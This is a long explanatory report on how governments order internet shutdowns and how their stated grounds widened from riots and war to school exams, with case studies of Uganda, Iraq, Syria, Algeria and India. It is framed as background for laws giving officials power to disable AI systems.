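# How the grounds for internet shutdowns widened from riots to school exams, and what this means for powers to disable AI systems

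## How governments order internet shutdowns and what counts as a wider ground

An internet shutdown is a deliberate disruption of internet or mobile service for a population or area, which an authority orders or carries out itself. The practice became widely known in January 2011, when the Egyptian government cut off internet access for most of the country during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak. *Internet shutdowns* (2022), a report by the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR), lists Egypt's shutdown among the first to capture global attention and records that hundreds of arrests and killings accompanied it.

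At first, governments cited uprisings, war and riots as reasons for internet shutdowns. Several later cut service to stop rumours, help with ordinary policing or prevent cheating in school exams. *Digital Hopes, Real Power* (York, 2026), an essay for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, describes shutdowns as once rare and now routine. The grounds for a power have widened when officials use it for purposes that are less grave than those that first justified it, or simply different from them. This is often called mission creep. The history is relevant to a newer kind of law that creates a disabling power, which is legal authority to make a developer or operator stop, withdraw or block an AI system. Such a statute has to say when officials may use the power, and internet shutdowns provide more than a decade of evidence on how such conditions work in practice.

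### One order from start to finish

The newspaper New Vision printed the order for Uganda's shutdown of January 2026 in *Uganda Communications Commission explains internet shutdown* (2026), which makes the process easy to follow. Two days before a general election, the Inter-Agency Security Committee sent what the order calls a "strong recommendation" to the Uganda Communications Commission, which licenses and regulates the country's telecom companies. The committee was the requesting agency, the body that asks for a shutdown rather than the one that orders it. (In an exam shutdown, this may be an education ministry.) The commission agreed, and on 13 January it wrote to every licensed mobile operator and internet provider. Indian law calls such a letter a suspension order. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights protested the next day in its *Press Release on the Suspension of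 Public Internet Access* (2026), which gives the same date and scope and adds the file number, ECO/436.

The commission's letter ordered operators to cut public internet access over mobile, fibre and satellite links at six that evening, and to stop selling new SIM cards. They could keep fixed connections open for a list of essential systems, including the national referral hospitals, transfers between banks, air traffic control and the electoral commission's network for tallying results, but they could not add to the list. An operator that could not carry out the order had to shut down its entire internet infrastructure, and one that disobeyed risked fines and licence suspension. The letter set no end date, and service would return only when the commission gave written notice.

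Traffic at the exchange point where Ugandan networks connect to one another fell from about 72 gigabits per second to 1, according to *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026), a review by Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. The exemptions worked only in part. A local contact quoted in the Internet Society's *Internet access suspended during elections* (2026) said that many local services that should have kept running had broken. Connections came back late on 17 January, after President Yoweri Museveni was declared the winner of a seventh term, but the commission kept social media and messaging apps restricted. OONI tests for censorship through volunteers' devices, and its *Uganda blocked social media following 2026 general election* (2026) shows WhatsApp, Facebook, Instagram and X blocked on several networks. The commission announced full restoration on 26 January.

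Ugandan officials had denied for weeks that there would be a shutdown. Cloudflare notes that they were still calling such claims "false, misleading" on 5 January. By then Starlink, the satellite internet service, had already switched off its users in Uganda at the commission's request.

How an operator's engineers carry out a shutdown order depends on the network. The internet consists of separately run networks that use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce to one another which addresses they can reach. If an operator withdraws its announcements, traffic from outside has no path to its customers. During Uganda's previous election shutdown, in 2021, Manojlovic, writing for RIPE Labs on polling day, counted 36 Ugandan networks visible from abroad on the morning of 13 January and a third fewer by midnight.

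Engineers can also leave the route announcements in place and have routers silently discard the traffic. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) shows that Iran has moved from withdrawing routes to discarding traffic. The share of Iranian address blocks visibly announced to the rest of the world fell from 85% to 55% in the 2019 shutdown, but stayed between 80% and 88% in the shutdowns of 2022 and 2026. Monitoring only the announcements would have missed the 2026 blackout, even though almost nothing got through.

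An operator can disable mobile data for a district simply by changing a configuration, without powering down the masts. To block a single app, providers install filters that drop traffic to listed destinations, or they make their domain name servers, which translate site names into addresses, return false answers. *A taxonomy of internet shutdowns* (Björksten, 2022), written for the advocacy group Access Now, sorts the methods into eight types, including cutting cables and turning off the power grid.

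### Gateways and licences

The speed of a shutdown depends largely on how many companies control the country's international links. The Internet Society explains that a state-controlled provider holding those links can isolate the country almost immediately, but where many providers have their own links, each must disconnect separately, which may take several hours. Iran's domestic operators depend on a state-run international gateway. In January 2026 the number of reachable machines fell by 98.7% on state telecom networks, 95.5% on commercial providers and 94.4% on mobile infrastructure. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka interpret the near-simultaneous collapse of separately run networks as a sign of one central switch. *Internet Shutdowns to Prevent Cheating During Exams* (Cupler, 2022), a study for the Lebanese digital rights group SMEX, gives the United States as the opposite case, because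 its thousands of providers would make a national order much harder to carry out.

Where private companies own the networks, governments can control them through licences, as they do through ownership elsewhere. The regulator that sends the letter can also halt the company's business by suspending its licence, which leaves the company little room to ask for a court order first. MTN Uganda and Airtel Uganda complied, and reportedly lost more than six million dollars in data revenue over the four days. OHCHR adds that governments may use licence terms to stop companies from telling the public what they have been asked to do, and that some companies reported threats against their staff and equipment.

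In France, by contrast, the prime minister wrote to four telecom operators in October 2026, two days before a protest, and asked them to be ready to block TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and X if violence broke out, according to Anadolu's *France reportedly asked telecom operators to prepare for social media restrictions*, which relays a report by the French outlet Blast. The operators expressed reservations and said they lacked the capacity to do it at such short notice.

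### Types of shutdown, and service blocking

A full shutdown takes a whole country offline, while a regional one affects a province, a city or a few streets. A mobile-only shutdown leaves fixed lines working, but OHCHR points out that it may amount to a complete blackout for the majority in countries where most people go online by phone and only the affluent can afford broadband. Authorities can also slow a connection until it is nearly useless, for instance by forcing phones back to 2G. This is harder to detect because it looks much like congestion from the outside.

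Service blocking cuts access to particular apps or sites but leaves the internet connection up. Jordan, for example, blocked Telegram nationwide in November 2026. Telecompaper's *Jordan blocks access to Telegram nationwide citing security risks* gives the government's reasons as cybercrime, extremism and threats to national security.

Many sources use "shutdown" both for cutting off internet access and for blocking a single app. The #KeepItOn coalition, the network of civil society groups whose records most researchers rely on, counts the blocking of WhatsApp as a shutdown because people use it to talk to each other, but treats the blocking of Wikipedia as censorship. A total such as the 313 shutdowns in 2025 cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Internet Freedom Under Threat* therefore covers measures of very different severity. Such totals are hard to use in a study of grounds. If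 a government once blacked out a province over a riot and now blocks one app over a rumour, it is acting for a weaker reason but using a milder measure, and a count that records each as one shutdown shows neither change.

### Stated ground, legal trigger and pretext

The stated ground is the reason an authority gives for a shutdown. In Uganda in 2026, the authorities cited online misinformation, electoral fraud and the incitement of violence. Some shutdowns have no stated ground. Cloudflare found that the Republic of Congo went almost entirely offline for about 60 hours around its presidential election in March 2026, and the authorities never explained why.

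A legal trigger is the condition a law sets for using a power, such as the "public emergency" in India's rules on suspending telecom services. An order can have a stated ground without a legal trigger. The Ugandan letter, for example, gives its reasons at some length but cites no section of any statute. Tech Economy's *PIN backs lawsuit against Uganda’s telecoms regulator, MTN and Airtel* describes the shutdown as lacking both public justification and a clear legal basis. The first criticism seems overstated, since the letter did offer a justification, but the second has more force.

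A pretext is a stated ground that is not the authority's real reason. For example, a government uses a pretext if it announces network maintenance for the hours of an opposition march but has no maintenance to do. Pretexts are rarely that easy to prove. OONI sets Uganda's stated concern about misinformation beside UN reports of widespread repression of opposition members and journalists before the vote, which gives some reason to suspect a pretext. But the timing doesn't settle the question, because an authority would want the internet off until a winner was declared whether it feared false results or wanted to stop people from documenting the count.

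### Four ways in which grounds widen

Officials can widen the grounds for shutdowns without changing the law by using it for less serious purposes. They may use a statute that allows shutdowns for "public safety" during a deadly riot, then use it a few years later to stop an exam paper from leaking. To show this, a researcher needs at least two orders under the same provision, a written record of their purposes, and an argument that the later purpose is less serious. The comparison cannot be made if this information is secret or an order does not name the provision. Vague wording makes such widening easier, and OHCHR finds that shutdown orders that have a legal basis generally rely on vaguely worded statutes that leave officials wide discretion.

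A government may also order the same kind of shutdown under a different law, citing a licence, a general policing statute or a treaty. Some states, OHCHR reports, have claimed authority for shutdowns from articles 34 and 35 of the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, a body founded to help countries connect their networks. If the new legal basis lets officials order a shutdown without meeting the original law's conditions, it is a parallel power. Evidence of the change can be found in the laws that successive orders cite or, where the orders are secret, in what government lawyers argue when someone sues. Informal shutdowns leave even less evidence. During the May 2013 elections, people in Malaysian Borneo told Access Now's helpline that the authorities had powered off the mobile masts around key polling stations. Björksten lists fewer legal hurdles as one of the advantages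 of such methods for governments.

In a third change, a government that used to respond to violence begins to act on a forecast of it. Signs of this are an order dated before the first recorded harm and verbs that describe harm as expected rather than past. A civil society group challenged Uganda's 2021 shutdown in the High Court of Uganda. According to the ruling, *Unwanted Witness (U) Ltd versus Attorney General*, the regulator said under oath that the National Security Council had decided that continued use of the internet "was likely to undermine public safety", that a ministry had put this in writing, and that the regulator had then directed the operators to suspend access. The court dismissed the case in October 2022, holding that the Constitutional Court had already settled the question and was the proper place for such claims, so no judge tested the forecast.

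Cutting access before harm begins widens the grounds for shutdowns only if the law, or earlier practice under it, required harm to be already under way. Some statutes have allowed preventive shutdowns from the start. The reported French request would not count as a widening, because the preparations came before any violence but the blocking was to begin only once violence broke out.

Finally, a one-off shutdown can become a scheduled one. The strongest evidence of this is a published timetable, in which one decision fixes a series of cuts in advance, as has happened with exams in the Middle East. Repeated shutdowns at the same kind of event are weaker evidence, because a government can repeat itself without having decided to do so in advance. Uganda interfered with access at its elections of 2016, 2021 and 2026. The last two shutdowns both ran from 13 to 18 January, but each followed a new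 request from a security body. Congo cut service at its elections in the same three years. A document showing that officials no longer ask each time whether the danger exists would settle the matter.

A harsher or longer shutdown does not by itself show that the grounds for shutdowns have widened. Uganda blocked social media in 2016 and shut down the whole internet in 2021, both times in response to the same sort of occasion. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) observed that short disruptions were turning into long-term controls in many countries, which may happen without any change in the official reason. Björksten writes that governments often justify filters by the need to block child abuse material and criminal sites, and that once the devices are in place, they can censor or shut down far more than that. Such equipment makes it easier to act on a new ground, but a researcher still has to find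 an order that does so to show that the grounds have widened.

None of the four depends on bad faith. Exam shutdowns are the clearest case. Cupler opposes them without exception, but she concedes that cheating undermines trust in a school system and is of great concern to the authorities. She objects that the shutdowns are disproportionate, because other methods exist and taking a whole country offline does more harm than the cheating. An education minister can sincerely want to protect an exam and still stretch a power that parliament granted for insurrections. Specific facts would suggest a pretext, such as a shutdown that continues well after the last exam, which OHCHR says has happened in several cases, or one that covers a restive province where nobody is sitting the exam. Without such facts, the sincere explanation is often more likely, and a court that asks only whether officials meant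 what they said will let the order stand.

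## Exam shutdowns in Iraq, Syria and Algeria

In 2015 Syria and Iraq cut off the internet to keep exam questions from spreading. Cupler treats these as the first documented exam shutdowns. APC, an international network of digital rights groups, also starts with these two countries and adds Algeria in 2016 and Mauritania in 2017. Iraq and Syria had both cut service during conflict before they did so for exams, as one would expect if governments extend a power from grave uses to lesser ones. Algeria, however, seems to have started with exams.

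### Iraq

The Iraqi government first cut off the internet in June 2014, when the militant group ISIS held several of the country's provinces. The government cited "the exceptional security situation that Iraq is experiencing", according to SMEX (2024). A year later it cut off the internet again to protect school exams, and it has done so every year since.

In about twelve months, Iraq therefore went from shutting down the internet over an insurgency to doing so for exams. Exams are plainly a less serious reason, but it is harder to tell whether officials stretched a legal power to cover them, because none of the announcements SMEX quotes cites a statute. Dhuha Refaat Allami, an Iraqi lawyer, told SMEX that cutting the internet for exams violates the 2005 constitution. Article 40 protects electronic communication, and she reads the constitution as requiring a judicial decision for any restriction,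 except in cases of security or legal necessity. Article 46 adds that any limit on a right must be based on a law and leave the essence of the right intact. On her reading, the security exception might have covered the 2014 shutdown, but an exam shutdown would be much harder to justify.

Usually, the education ministry asks for an exam shutdown, the Council of Ministers (the cabinet) approves it, and the communications ministry carries it out. Ammar Daoud Al-Ithawi, a communications specialist at Al-Nahrain University, told SMEX that the communications ministry's contracts with outside internet companies oblige it to pay as much as $4 million in compensation for the damage to service.

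In October 2019, during mass protests, Iraqi authorities blocked most social media and cut off internet access almost completely. SMEX says the aim was to obstruct demonstrators and disrupt their movements, and records no official reason. Shafaq News' *Iraq’s reduced internet shutdown during exams sparks debate over effectiveness* (2026) cites rights organisations' estimate that the country lost nearly $951 million in one week. The lawyer Mohammed Joumaa sued the communications minister over the protest shutdowns that year.

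Iraq's protest blackout came four years after its first exam shutdown, so the grounds for shutdowns there did not steadily become more trivial. Cupler warns that exam shutdowns may normalise cutting the internet for other arbitrary reasons. The Iraqi dates fit that warning but are weak evidence for it, because the government had already cut service over ISIS in 2014 and probably did not need exam shutdowns as a precedent.

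The first serious resistance came from inside the government. Before the final exams due to start on 9 June 2023, the communications minister, Hayam Al-Yasiri, confirmed that her ministry had refused the education ministry's request for a blackout. Kurdistan 24's *Iraq’s communication ministry refuses to enforce internet blackout for final exams* describes 2023 as the first year the ministry decided to stop the blackouts. SMEX and Access Now (2025) also date the refusal to 2023. On 22 May that year, Access Now had published an open letter asking the prime minister to end exam shutdowns at an upcoming cabinet meeting.

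The ministry responsible for carrying out shutdowns had refused, but it did not have the final say. The government reversed its decision and cut the internet in June, July, August and September 2023.

In 2024, Iraq's primary school exams began on 12 May with the internet on, for the first time since 2015. Kareem Alsayed, the education ministry's spokesperson, told SMEX that these were the first exams held "under good security conditions", and that weak security had led the ministry to shut down the internet in the past. A week later, on 19 May, the communications ministry announced that it would cut service from 6:00 to 8:00 on exam mornings, beginning with the middle school finals on 21 May. It cited "higher directives" and a request from the education ministry.

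Alsayed's remark implies that nine years of exam shutdowns grew out of the conflict. He may be partly right, since papers are presumably easier to steal where the state has trouble guarding them, and the two grounds could have overlapped in 2015. But he was one official speaking in hindsight, and his own ministry asked for shutdowns again within days, when security can hardly have changed. The level of the exam explains the difference better. Najwa Kakayi, a member of the Education Committee, told SMEX at the time that the primary exams might go ahead without a shutdown while discussions continued about the intermediate and preparatory levels, where pupils have more to gain from a leaked paper. She called the shutdowns a yearly "precautionary step" and did not mention security conditions.

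Iraqi authorities cut service 51 times between late May and mid-September 2025, 35 times nationwide and 16 regionally, by Access Now's count, which treats each interruption separately. The daily interruptions have since become shorter. For the second round of exams in August 2025, the communications ministry announced two hours a day, according to Shafaq News. 964media's *90-minute internet shutdown approved for exams as new minister proposes alternatives* reports that on 19 May 2026 the cabinet approved 90 minutes, from 6:00 to 7:30. When another round for middle schools began on 26 August, the government cut service for only 50 minutes, from 6:20 to 7:10. The Internet Society (2026) reproduces a timetable for that round with 15 exams up to 12 September. If the authorities cut service for each exam, the country lost 12.5 hours of service, compared with 22.5 hours at 90 minutes per exam.

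These figures may overstate the practical relief. Al-Ithawi told SMEX that Iraq's cache servers, which keep copies of popular content close to users, need about eleven hours to return to normal after a cut. If he is right, a 50-minute interruption at dawn still slows connections for most of the day. The cuts are shorter, but officials still impose them on a country of about 47 million people on the same stated ground of protecting school exams.

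The new communications minister, Mustafa Sanad, wants to make shutdowns unnecessary. He announced his plan in the same video statement as the 90-minute decision. His ministry would prepare a bank of 4,000 to 5,000 questions, and the education minister would hold a device that selects from them at random when a button is pressed at seven in the morning. Every school would then print the same paper at the same time. Because the paper would not exist until that morning, nobody could leak it overnight.

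The plan also suggests that the Iraqi shutdowns are meant to stop papers leaking on their way to schools, more than to stop pupils looking up answers in the exam hall. The Internet Society describes it as a way to do without the centralised distribution of papers and therefore without the shutdowns, which take place early in the morning. The minister's system would need every school online at 7:00, in the middle of the shutdown the cabinet had just ordered, so the government could not phase it in under the existing schedule. It would also create new things to guard, the device and the question bank, and would need a working printer in each of more than 7,000 exam centres. By late August the shutdowns were shorter but had not stopped.

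The Kurdistan Region in northern Iraq has its own exams and shutdowns. Salar (2026) reports in *Internet Services to Be Suspended During Grade 12 Examination Days* that the regional transport and communications ministry, at the education ministry's request, scheduled one-hour shutdowns from 6:30 to 7:30 on five days between 24 June and 8 July 2026. The order also covered voice and multimedia messaging. It exempted banks, cash machines, international airports and smart electricity meters, among other services.

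### Syria

The Syrian government cut off internet service in June 2011, during the Arab Spring. A much larger outage followed on 29 November 2012, during the civil war. The monitoring firm Renesys found that 92% of Syria's routed networks had gone offline, beginning at 10:26 UTC, according to The Verge's *Syrian internet goes dark in the midst of violent upheaval* (2012). The cause was still uncertain that day, so the 2011 case is firmer evidence of a government shutdown. Neither case comes with a stated ground to compare with those of later orders.

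Sources differ on when Syria's exam shutdowns began. Cupler and APC give 2015, while Access Now's *Internet shutdowns during exams* (2021) describes the practice as regular since 2016 and documents at least 12 shutdowns since then. Both dates can be right if the first shutdown came in 2015 and the shutdowns became yearly, or Access Now began recording them, in 2016. The better date for the first shutdown is therefore 2015.

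By 2021 the authorities were cutting off internet access across the whole country for at least four and a half hours on exam days between 31 May and 22 June. The education minister, Darem Tabbaa, said this might be the last year of shutdowns if a new method using encryption and surveillance cameras worked. SMEX quotes him as saying the shutdowns had served "to avoid sudden disruptions" that could affect students, parents and exam officials.

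Syria's education ministry adopted an encrypted system for delivering exams in 2021, but the shutdowns continued. The Record's *It's exam time in Syria — and that means internet shutdowns* (2022) describes two in the first week of the next exam season, on 30 May and 2 June, each lasting three and a half hours. The network analyst Doug Madory thought that engineers had withdrawn the routes through which traffic enters the country. In August 2022 the telecom company published another shutdown timetable. It said the education ministry had requested the measure to help the exams run smoothly and, borrowing some of the vocabulary of national security, to "counter cyber intrusions and attacks" on them.

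In 2024 the shutdowns began on 26 May, again at the education ministry's request. According to that day's notice, reproduced by the Internet Society (2024), the internet would be off from 6:00 to 11:00 and telephone service from 8:00 to 9:30. On 6 June a mother and her three children died in a house fire in Al-Dimas, west of Damascus, during one of these shutdowns. Mazen Aoun, the president of a nearby municipality, told SMEX (2024) that the shutdown had delayed the call to the fire service, so his staff had to fight the fire with the municipality's own tanker. SMEX argues that the family could have survived with a working connection. Nobody can be sure of that, but the delay alone is a serious harm to weigh against the secrecy of an exam.

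Bashar al-Assad's government fell at the end of 2024, and its successor kept shutting down the internet during exams. Access Now counts 11 nationwide disruptions between 21 June and 3 August 2025. This time the ministries of communications and education issued a joint statement that included something like an apology. They promised to cut only mobile service, leaving landlines and fixed internet on, to limit the cuts to the shortest time and smallest area possible, and to compensate users. They said they had studied alternatives but could not introduce any in time for the exams.

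The Internet Society (2025) reproduces the timetable, in which interruptions lasted from 45 minutes for most of the lower-level exams to two hours and 45 minutes for one of the high school papers. The 11 interruptions totaled a little over 15 hours, about as much as three mornings on the 2024 schedule. The new government had made the shutdowns considerably shorter.

The promise to spare fixed lines is more doubtful. On 24 June, between 8:15 and 9:00, two monitoring services recorded a considerable fall in Syria's national traffic. A mobile-only cut could also cause such a fall if most people go online by phone, so this does not prove that the authorities cut fixed lines. Access Now reports that the disruptions affected both mobile and broadband users, but its later campaign page, *Tell governments* (2026), mentions only mobile telecommunications for the same exams. Most likely, at least some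 fixed connections went down on some mornings, but confirming this would require a breakdown of traffic by network.

Syria very probably kept its network on during the secondary exams that began on 6 June 2026 with 368,596 candidates. Syrian Future Movement's *The start of the 2026 high school exams* (2026), a statement by a political group, commends the communications ministry for deciding not to interrupt telephone or internet service and for giving the education ministry technical alternatives. A day earlier, Euronews' *امتحانات بلا حجب* (2026) had reported that some Arab states were giving up exam shutdowns this year to avoid heavy economic losses.

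Traffic data also suggest that Syria did not repeat its 2025 exam shutdowns in 2026. *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026), Cloudflare's review of disruptions from April to June, lists exam shutdowns in Iraq and Sudan but none in Syria. The list is not exhaustive and omits an Iraqi shutdown on 20 May that the Internet Society (2026) recorded, so Syria's absence proves little by itself. But Syria appeared in Cloudflare's *Shutdown season* (2025) and *Online outages* (2025), which cover the months of the 2025 exams, so a repeat of that series would probably have been listed too.

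When the exams ended on 28 June, the education minister, Mohammad Abdulrahman Turko, said that there had been no breaches or leaks. According to Alassi (2026), in *وزير التربية والتعليم*, a report for the state news agency SANA, he thanked the interior ministry for transporting and guarding the questions, and the communications ministry, among others, for helping to keep the exams secure. The next day the education ministry's director of exams, Mahmoud Habboub, told Hassan (2026), in *مدير الامتحانات بوزارة التربية*, that two measures had helped: delivering papers to centres at a set time before each exam, and jamming signals inside the centres where staff print the questions. Neither official mentioned a national shutdown. If their account is accurate, jamming in a few printing centres and better-guarded transport replaced a measure that had affected a population of nearly 25 million.

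### Algeria

In 2016, Algeria's government blocked social media after questions leaked from the baccalaureate, the school-leaving exam that determines who may go to university. In 2018, it cut internet access nationwide during the exams. Access Now dates Algeria's nationwide shutdowns from 2016, presumably because it counts blocking a major platform as a shutdown. The distinction between blocking platforms and cutting access matters here because it shows that Algeria first widened the measure while still using it to protect exams.

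Algeria's mass protests began in February 2019, and the blocks that accompanied them came about three years after the first exam block. Unless an earlier political shutdown has gone unnoticed, Algeria used blocks for exams before it used them for protests, the reverse of the order in Iraq and Syria. A government that disrupts the internet every June for a reason many parents accept already has the equipment and working relations with operators in place when a political crisis arrives.

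The exam shutdowns may not have made the protest blocks more likely. Egypt shut down the internet in 2011 without having done so for exams first, and an Algerian government facing its largest protests in decades might well have done the same. The dates show that the protest blocks didn't come first, but they don't establish much more.

In 2020 Algeria's government amended the penal code to make cheating in exams a crime, with up to three years in prison and a fine. The penalty rises to as much as 15 years if the cheating, or the publication of questions, forces the authorities to cancel an exam in full or in part. Access Now found both the law and the shutdowns in use in 2021, even though the law lets the authorities punish people who leak questions without disconnecting everyone else. That year the justice ministry charged 77 students with publishing baccalaureate questions and answers,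 and courts sentenced 33 of them to between six and 18 months in prison.

On 20 June 2021, the Algerian authorities cut the internet from 8:00 to 12:00 while 731,000 students sat their first paper. They then cut it during exam sessions and slowed it heavily between them, including at lunchtime and overnight. President Abdelmadjid Tebboune had said on television that he would "no longer tolerate" the practice, but his statement, like the Syrian minister's promise that year, had little effect.

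Algeria moved away from full shutdowns more gradually. They were still disrupting connections in spring 2024, when Cloudflare included the country with Syria and Iraq in its review of exam disruptions. By 2025 the government was blocking particular messaging apps during exam hours instead of cutting the whole connection, and Access Now notes that many people reported little or no effect. The education minister acknowledged that cutting the internet had been "one of the means used so far" to protect exams, and said the government would adopt alternatives that did not harm businesses and merchants. That condition suggests that economic cost was a major factor in the decision. Algerian experts had estimated losses of 500 million dinars per hour of shutdown. Access Now thinks public pressure and campaigning may also have helped.

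By 2025, Algeria had thus roughly returned to its 2016 method, a milder measure imposed on the same ground. It is less clear what Algeria did in 2026. Ohlsen lists no Algerian disruption during the baccalaureate, which ran from 7 to 11 June, and this is evidence against a national shutdown. But messaging apps could have been blocked for a few hours without visibly reducing the country's traffic.

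### Jordan, Sudan and Kenya

Other governments adopted the same justification but used different methods. Jordan's telecom regulator blocked messaging apps in and around exam schools in 2021 as a "precautionary step". No block was reported during the 2023 exams, but Access Now's *Tell MENA authorities* records that WhatsApp and Telegram were blocked again in 2024. In 2025 the regulator stopped nine messaging apps by cutting service from a few mobile masts near exam centres for about 90 minutes a day, while leaving calls and text messages working. In Sudan, the public prosecutor ordered mobile internet shut off for three hours on exam days in 2020 and 2021, at the education ministry's request. Sudanese authorities announced another shutdown for the December 2024 exams, but nobody reported one. They then cut mobile service on four days in July 2025, starting only midway through the exam period,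 which led some observers to suspect that they wanted to control information about the war. Ohlsen records ten more Sudanese shutdowns between 13 and 23 April 2026, each lasting about three and a half hours. Kenya has blocked Telegram countrywide during its secondary school exams for three years running. Indian states have cut mobile internet for exams under a legal rule on public emergencies.

### Whether the shutdowns prevent leaks

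No one appears to have measured whether exam shutdowns reduce leaks. Access Now says there is "no evidence that they are effective", and Cupler concludes that they do not prevent cheating. SMEX, slightly more cautiously, calls the evidence limited or even nonexistent. All three campaign against the shutdowns, as does the Internet Society, which funded Cupler's study. But the officials they quote offer assurances and no figures.

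The critics' best evidence is that exams leaked despite the shutdowns. In June 2022 the Iraqi education ministry postponed a mathematics exam because the questions had leaked, and the authorities later arrested several of the ministry's own employees. Kurdistan 24 also cites an NBC report on Facebook groups that shared exam questions for as little as nine dollars. In Shafaq News' account of the 2026 debate, critics likewise trace the leaks to official institutions. A shutdown that starts at six on the morning of the exam can't stop an employee who has the paper a day early from selling it the evening before.

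Cases like these show that the shutdowns fail to stop some leaks, perhaps the most damaging ones, but a short shutdown could still plausibly delay one kind. If someone at a school opens the sealed packet an hour before the exam and photographs the questions, they can't send the photograph without a connection until the candidates are at their desks. Iraq's early-morning timing suits that purpose fairly well. Syria's five-hour blackouts in 2024 and Algeria's overnight slowing of connections went far beyond it. Even a short shutdown doesn't block everyone, because Iraqis make extensive use of roaming electronic SIM cards during shutdowns, according to Al-Ithawi, and a determined cheat could do the same.

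A fair test would compare similar exams with and without a shutdown. Governments have unintentionally created the conditions for this comparison in Jordan in 2023, in Iraqi primary schools in May 2024, in Sudan in December 2024 and, it seems, in Syria in 2026. Only the Syrian authorities have a verdict on record, which is that no questions leaked. They were judging their own work, and they had also tightened controls on transport and printing, so the effect of leaving the internet on can't be isolated. Syria is still the most useful case available, because its government had cut service 11 times the summer before, then held exams for more than 800,000 candidates without a shutdown and said it was satisfied.

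The ministries do have a case. In much of the region, a single set of final exams determines which universities and subjects a student may apply for, and a leak can force the state to repeat an exam for an entire year group. Students who don't cheat have good reason to want the questions kept secret. Access Now notes that some governments have called exam integrity a matter of national security. Syria's education ministry defended the 2024 shutdowns as a way "to ensure the fairness and integrity" of the exams, and in Iraq, Kakayi argued that they reduce confusion among students and keep questions confidential. SMEX concedes that some Iraqi parents and teachers support them.

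The case for exam shutdowns gives no reason to think that disconnecting a country protects honest students better than guarding the papers would. The benefit must also outweigh the harm to everyone else, and the size of that harm is uncertain. SMEX gives an unattributed estimate that one day's shutdown costs Iraq's economy about $1.4 million, whereas the estimate for the 2019 protests works out at well over $100 million a day. The protest blackout lasted far longer each day than an exam shutdown, but that alone would not explain a difference of almost a hundredfold, so the two estimates must use very different methods. Neither is reliable enough to support an argument about proportionality. The testimony is easier to judge. An Iraqi student told SMEX that he had given up an online business because its sales fell with every round of shutdowns, and a Syrian translator accepted lower pay because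 she could not promise to meet deadlines.

Most countries protect their national exam questions without disrupting the internet. South Korea isolates its question writers for up to 38 days before the exam. Finland has moved its national exams onto a secure digital system, as the Syrian Future Movement points out in urging Syria to follow. Encrypted delivery is the most commonly suggested alternative. Officials send the exam paper in encrypted form and release the key shortly before the exam, so a stolen file is unreadable until then. This protects the questions in transit, but not from insiders who see them while they are being written, translated or printed. Habboub's jammers in the printing centres partly address that weakness.

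An alternative has not been enough to end the shutdowns, however. Syria adopted encrypted delivery in 2021 but cut the internet for four more exam seasons, and in 2025 its new government still said that no alternative would be ready in time. The education ministry had little reason to risk leaving the internet on. If an exam paper then leaked, people would blame the ministry, whereas the harm from a shutdown fell on shopkeepers, patients and the communications budget.

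## India: from riots to rumours, exams and routine policing

Unlike the Iraqi announcements, Indian shutdown orders usually cite a statute. Officials have used the same few legal words to justify shutdowns over riots, rumours and recruitment tests, so the orders show how a trigger can widen without a change in its wording.

### The legal trigger

For most of the internet's history in India, the relevant law was the Indian Telegraph Act of 1885. Section 5(2) allowed the central government or a state government to stop messages in a "public emergency" or "in the interest of the public safety". Officials also had to record in writing why they found the step "necessary or expedient" for one of five purposes: protecting India's sovereignty and integrity, state security, good relations with other countries, public order, or stopping people from inciting an offence. The section refers to a "message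 or class of messages", which has to be read generously to include all the mobile data in a district.

The Act does not define "public emergency" or "public safety". *Suspension of Telecom Services/Internet and Its Impact* (2021), a report to India's parliament by its Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, records officials' answers when members asked what the terms meant. The telecom department referred them back to section 5(2). The home ministry conceded that the Act did not define a public emergency, but thought the section as a whole made the term's general meaning clear, and cited a 1976 Supreme Court ruling. The ministry's witness then suggested that the telecom department, which administers the Act, would have to search it for an explanation.

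Until 2017 officials mostly ordered shutdowns under a different law, Section 144 of the old Code of Criminal Procedure. It let a magistrate order people to do something, or refrain from it, to prevent an imminent threat to the public peace. Indians know it best as the power to ban gatherings. It did not mention telecoms or require a public emergency, and a local magistrate could sign the order without asking the state capital. Officials could therefore order shutdowns under an easier test, and the committee concluded that they had used the section "in an arbitrary manner". The government can also cut service by suspending a telecom licence whenever it thinks this necessary or expedient in the public interest.

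The Department of Telecommunications' *Temporary Suspension of Telecom Services (Public Emergency or Public Safety) Rules, 2017* moved the decision up to the home secretary of India or of a state. In unavoidable circumstances, an authorised officer of at least joint secretary rank, a senior grade in the civil service, could issue the order instead, but it lapsed unless the home secretary confirmed it within 24 hours. Every order had to contain reasons. A review committee of three senior officials had to meet within five working days and record whether the order complied with section 5(2), though the rules did not expressly let the committee cancel it. The rules set no time limit, did not require officials to publish their orders, and left the grounds for a shutdown as vague as before. In November 2020, after a Supreme Court ruling, the government capped each order at 15 days.

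The rules may not have ended the use of section 144. The telecom department's top official told the committee that shutdowns now took place under the rules, but said this was only a personal understanding. Neither ministry could say whether any state still used section 144. The code that replaced the old one in 2024 keeps the same power in section 163. Officials in Kashmir used it in 2025 to ban unauthorised VPNs, which people use to get around blocks, and phone searches led to around 800 arrests, according to The Wire (2026).

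The Telecommunications Act 2023 repealed the Telegraph Act but kept its conditions for suspending services. PRS Legislative Research's *Draft Telecom Rules 2024* (2024), a briefing from an Indian research institute, explains that a suspension still requires a public emergency or a public safety interest, together with a listed purpose such as public order. The Department of Telecommunications' *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension of Services) Rules, 2024* (2024) now require officials to publish each order, limit it to a defined area, a type of service and at most 15 days, and first consider whether other reasonable means would achieve the aim. The review committee may set an order aside, although all its members are still officials. Neither the rules nor the 2023 Act defines a public emergency or public safety.

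### From Kashmir to a recruitment exam

The early shutdowns were about security. By 2012 the authorities in Kashmir, where an armed insurgency had begun in 1989, were cutting mobile services on national holidays such as Republic Day as a precaution against militant attacks. They cut mobile internet for months in 2016, during the unrest that followed the killing of militant commander Burhan Wani. In August 2019, when the central government revoked the region's autonomy, the authorities cut off phones as well as the internet. The government told the parliamentary committee that it had imposed the long Kashmir shutdown for national security.

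India's preventive shutdowns date back at least to the first holiday shutdowns in Kashmir. But the authorities imposed those because they expected armed attacks, which had happened repeatedly in the region.

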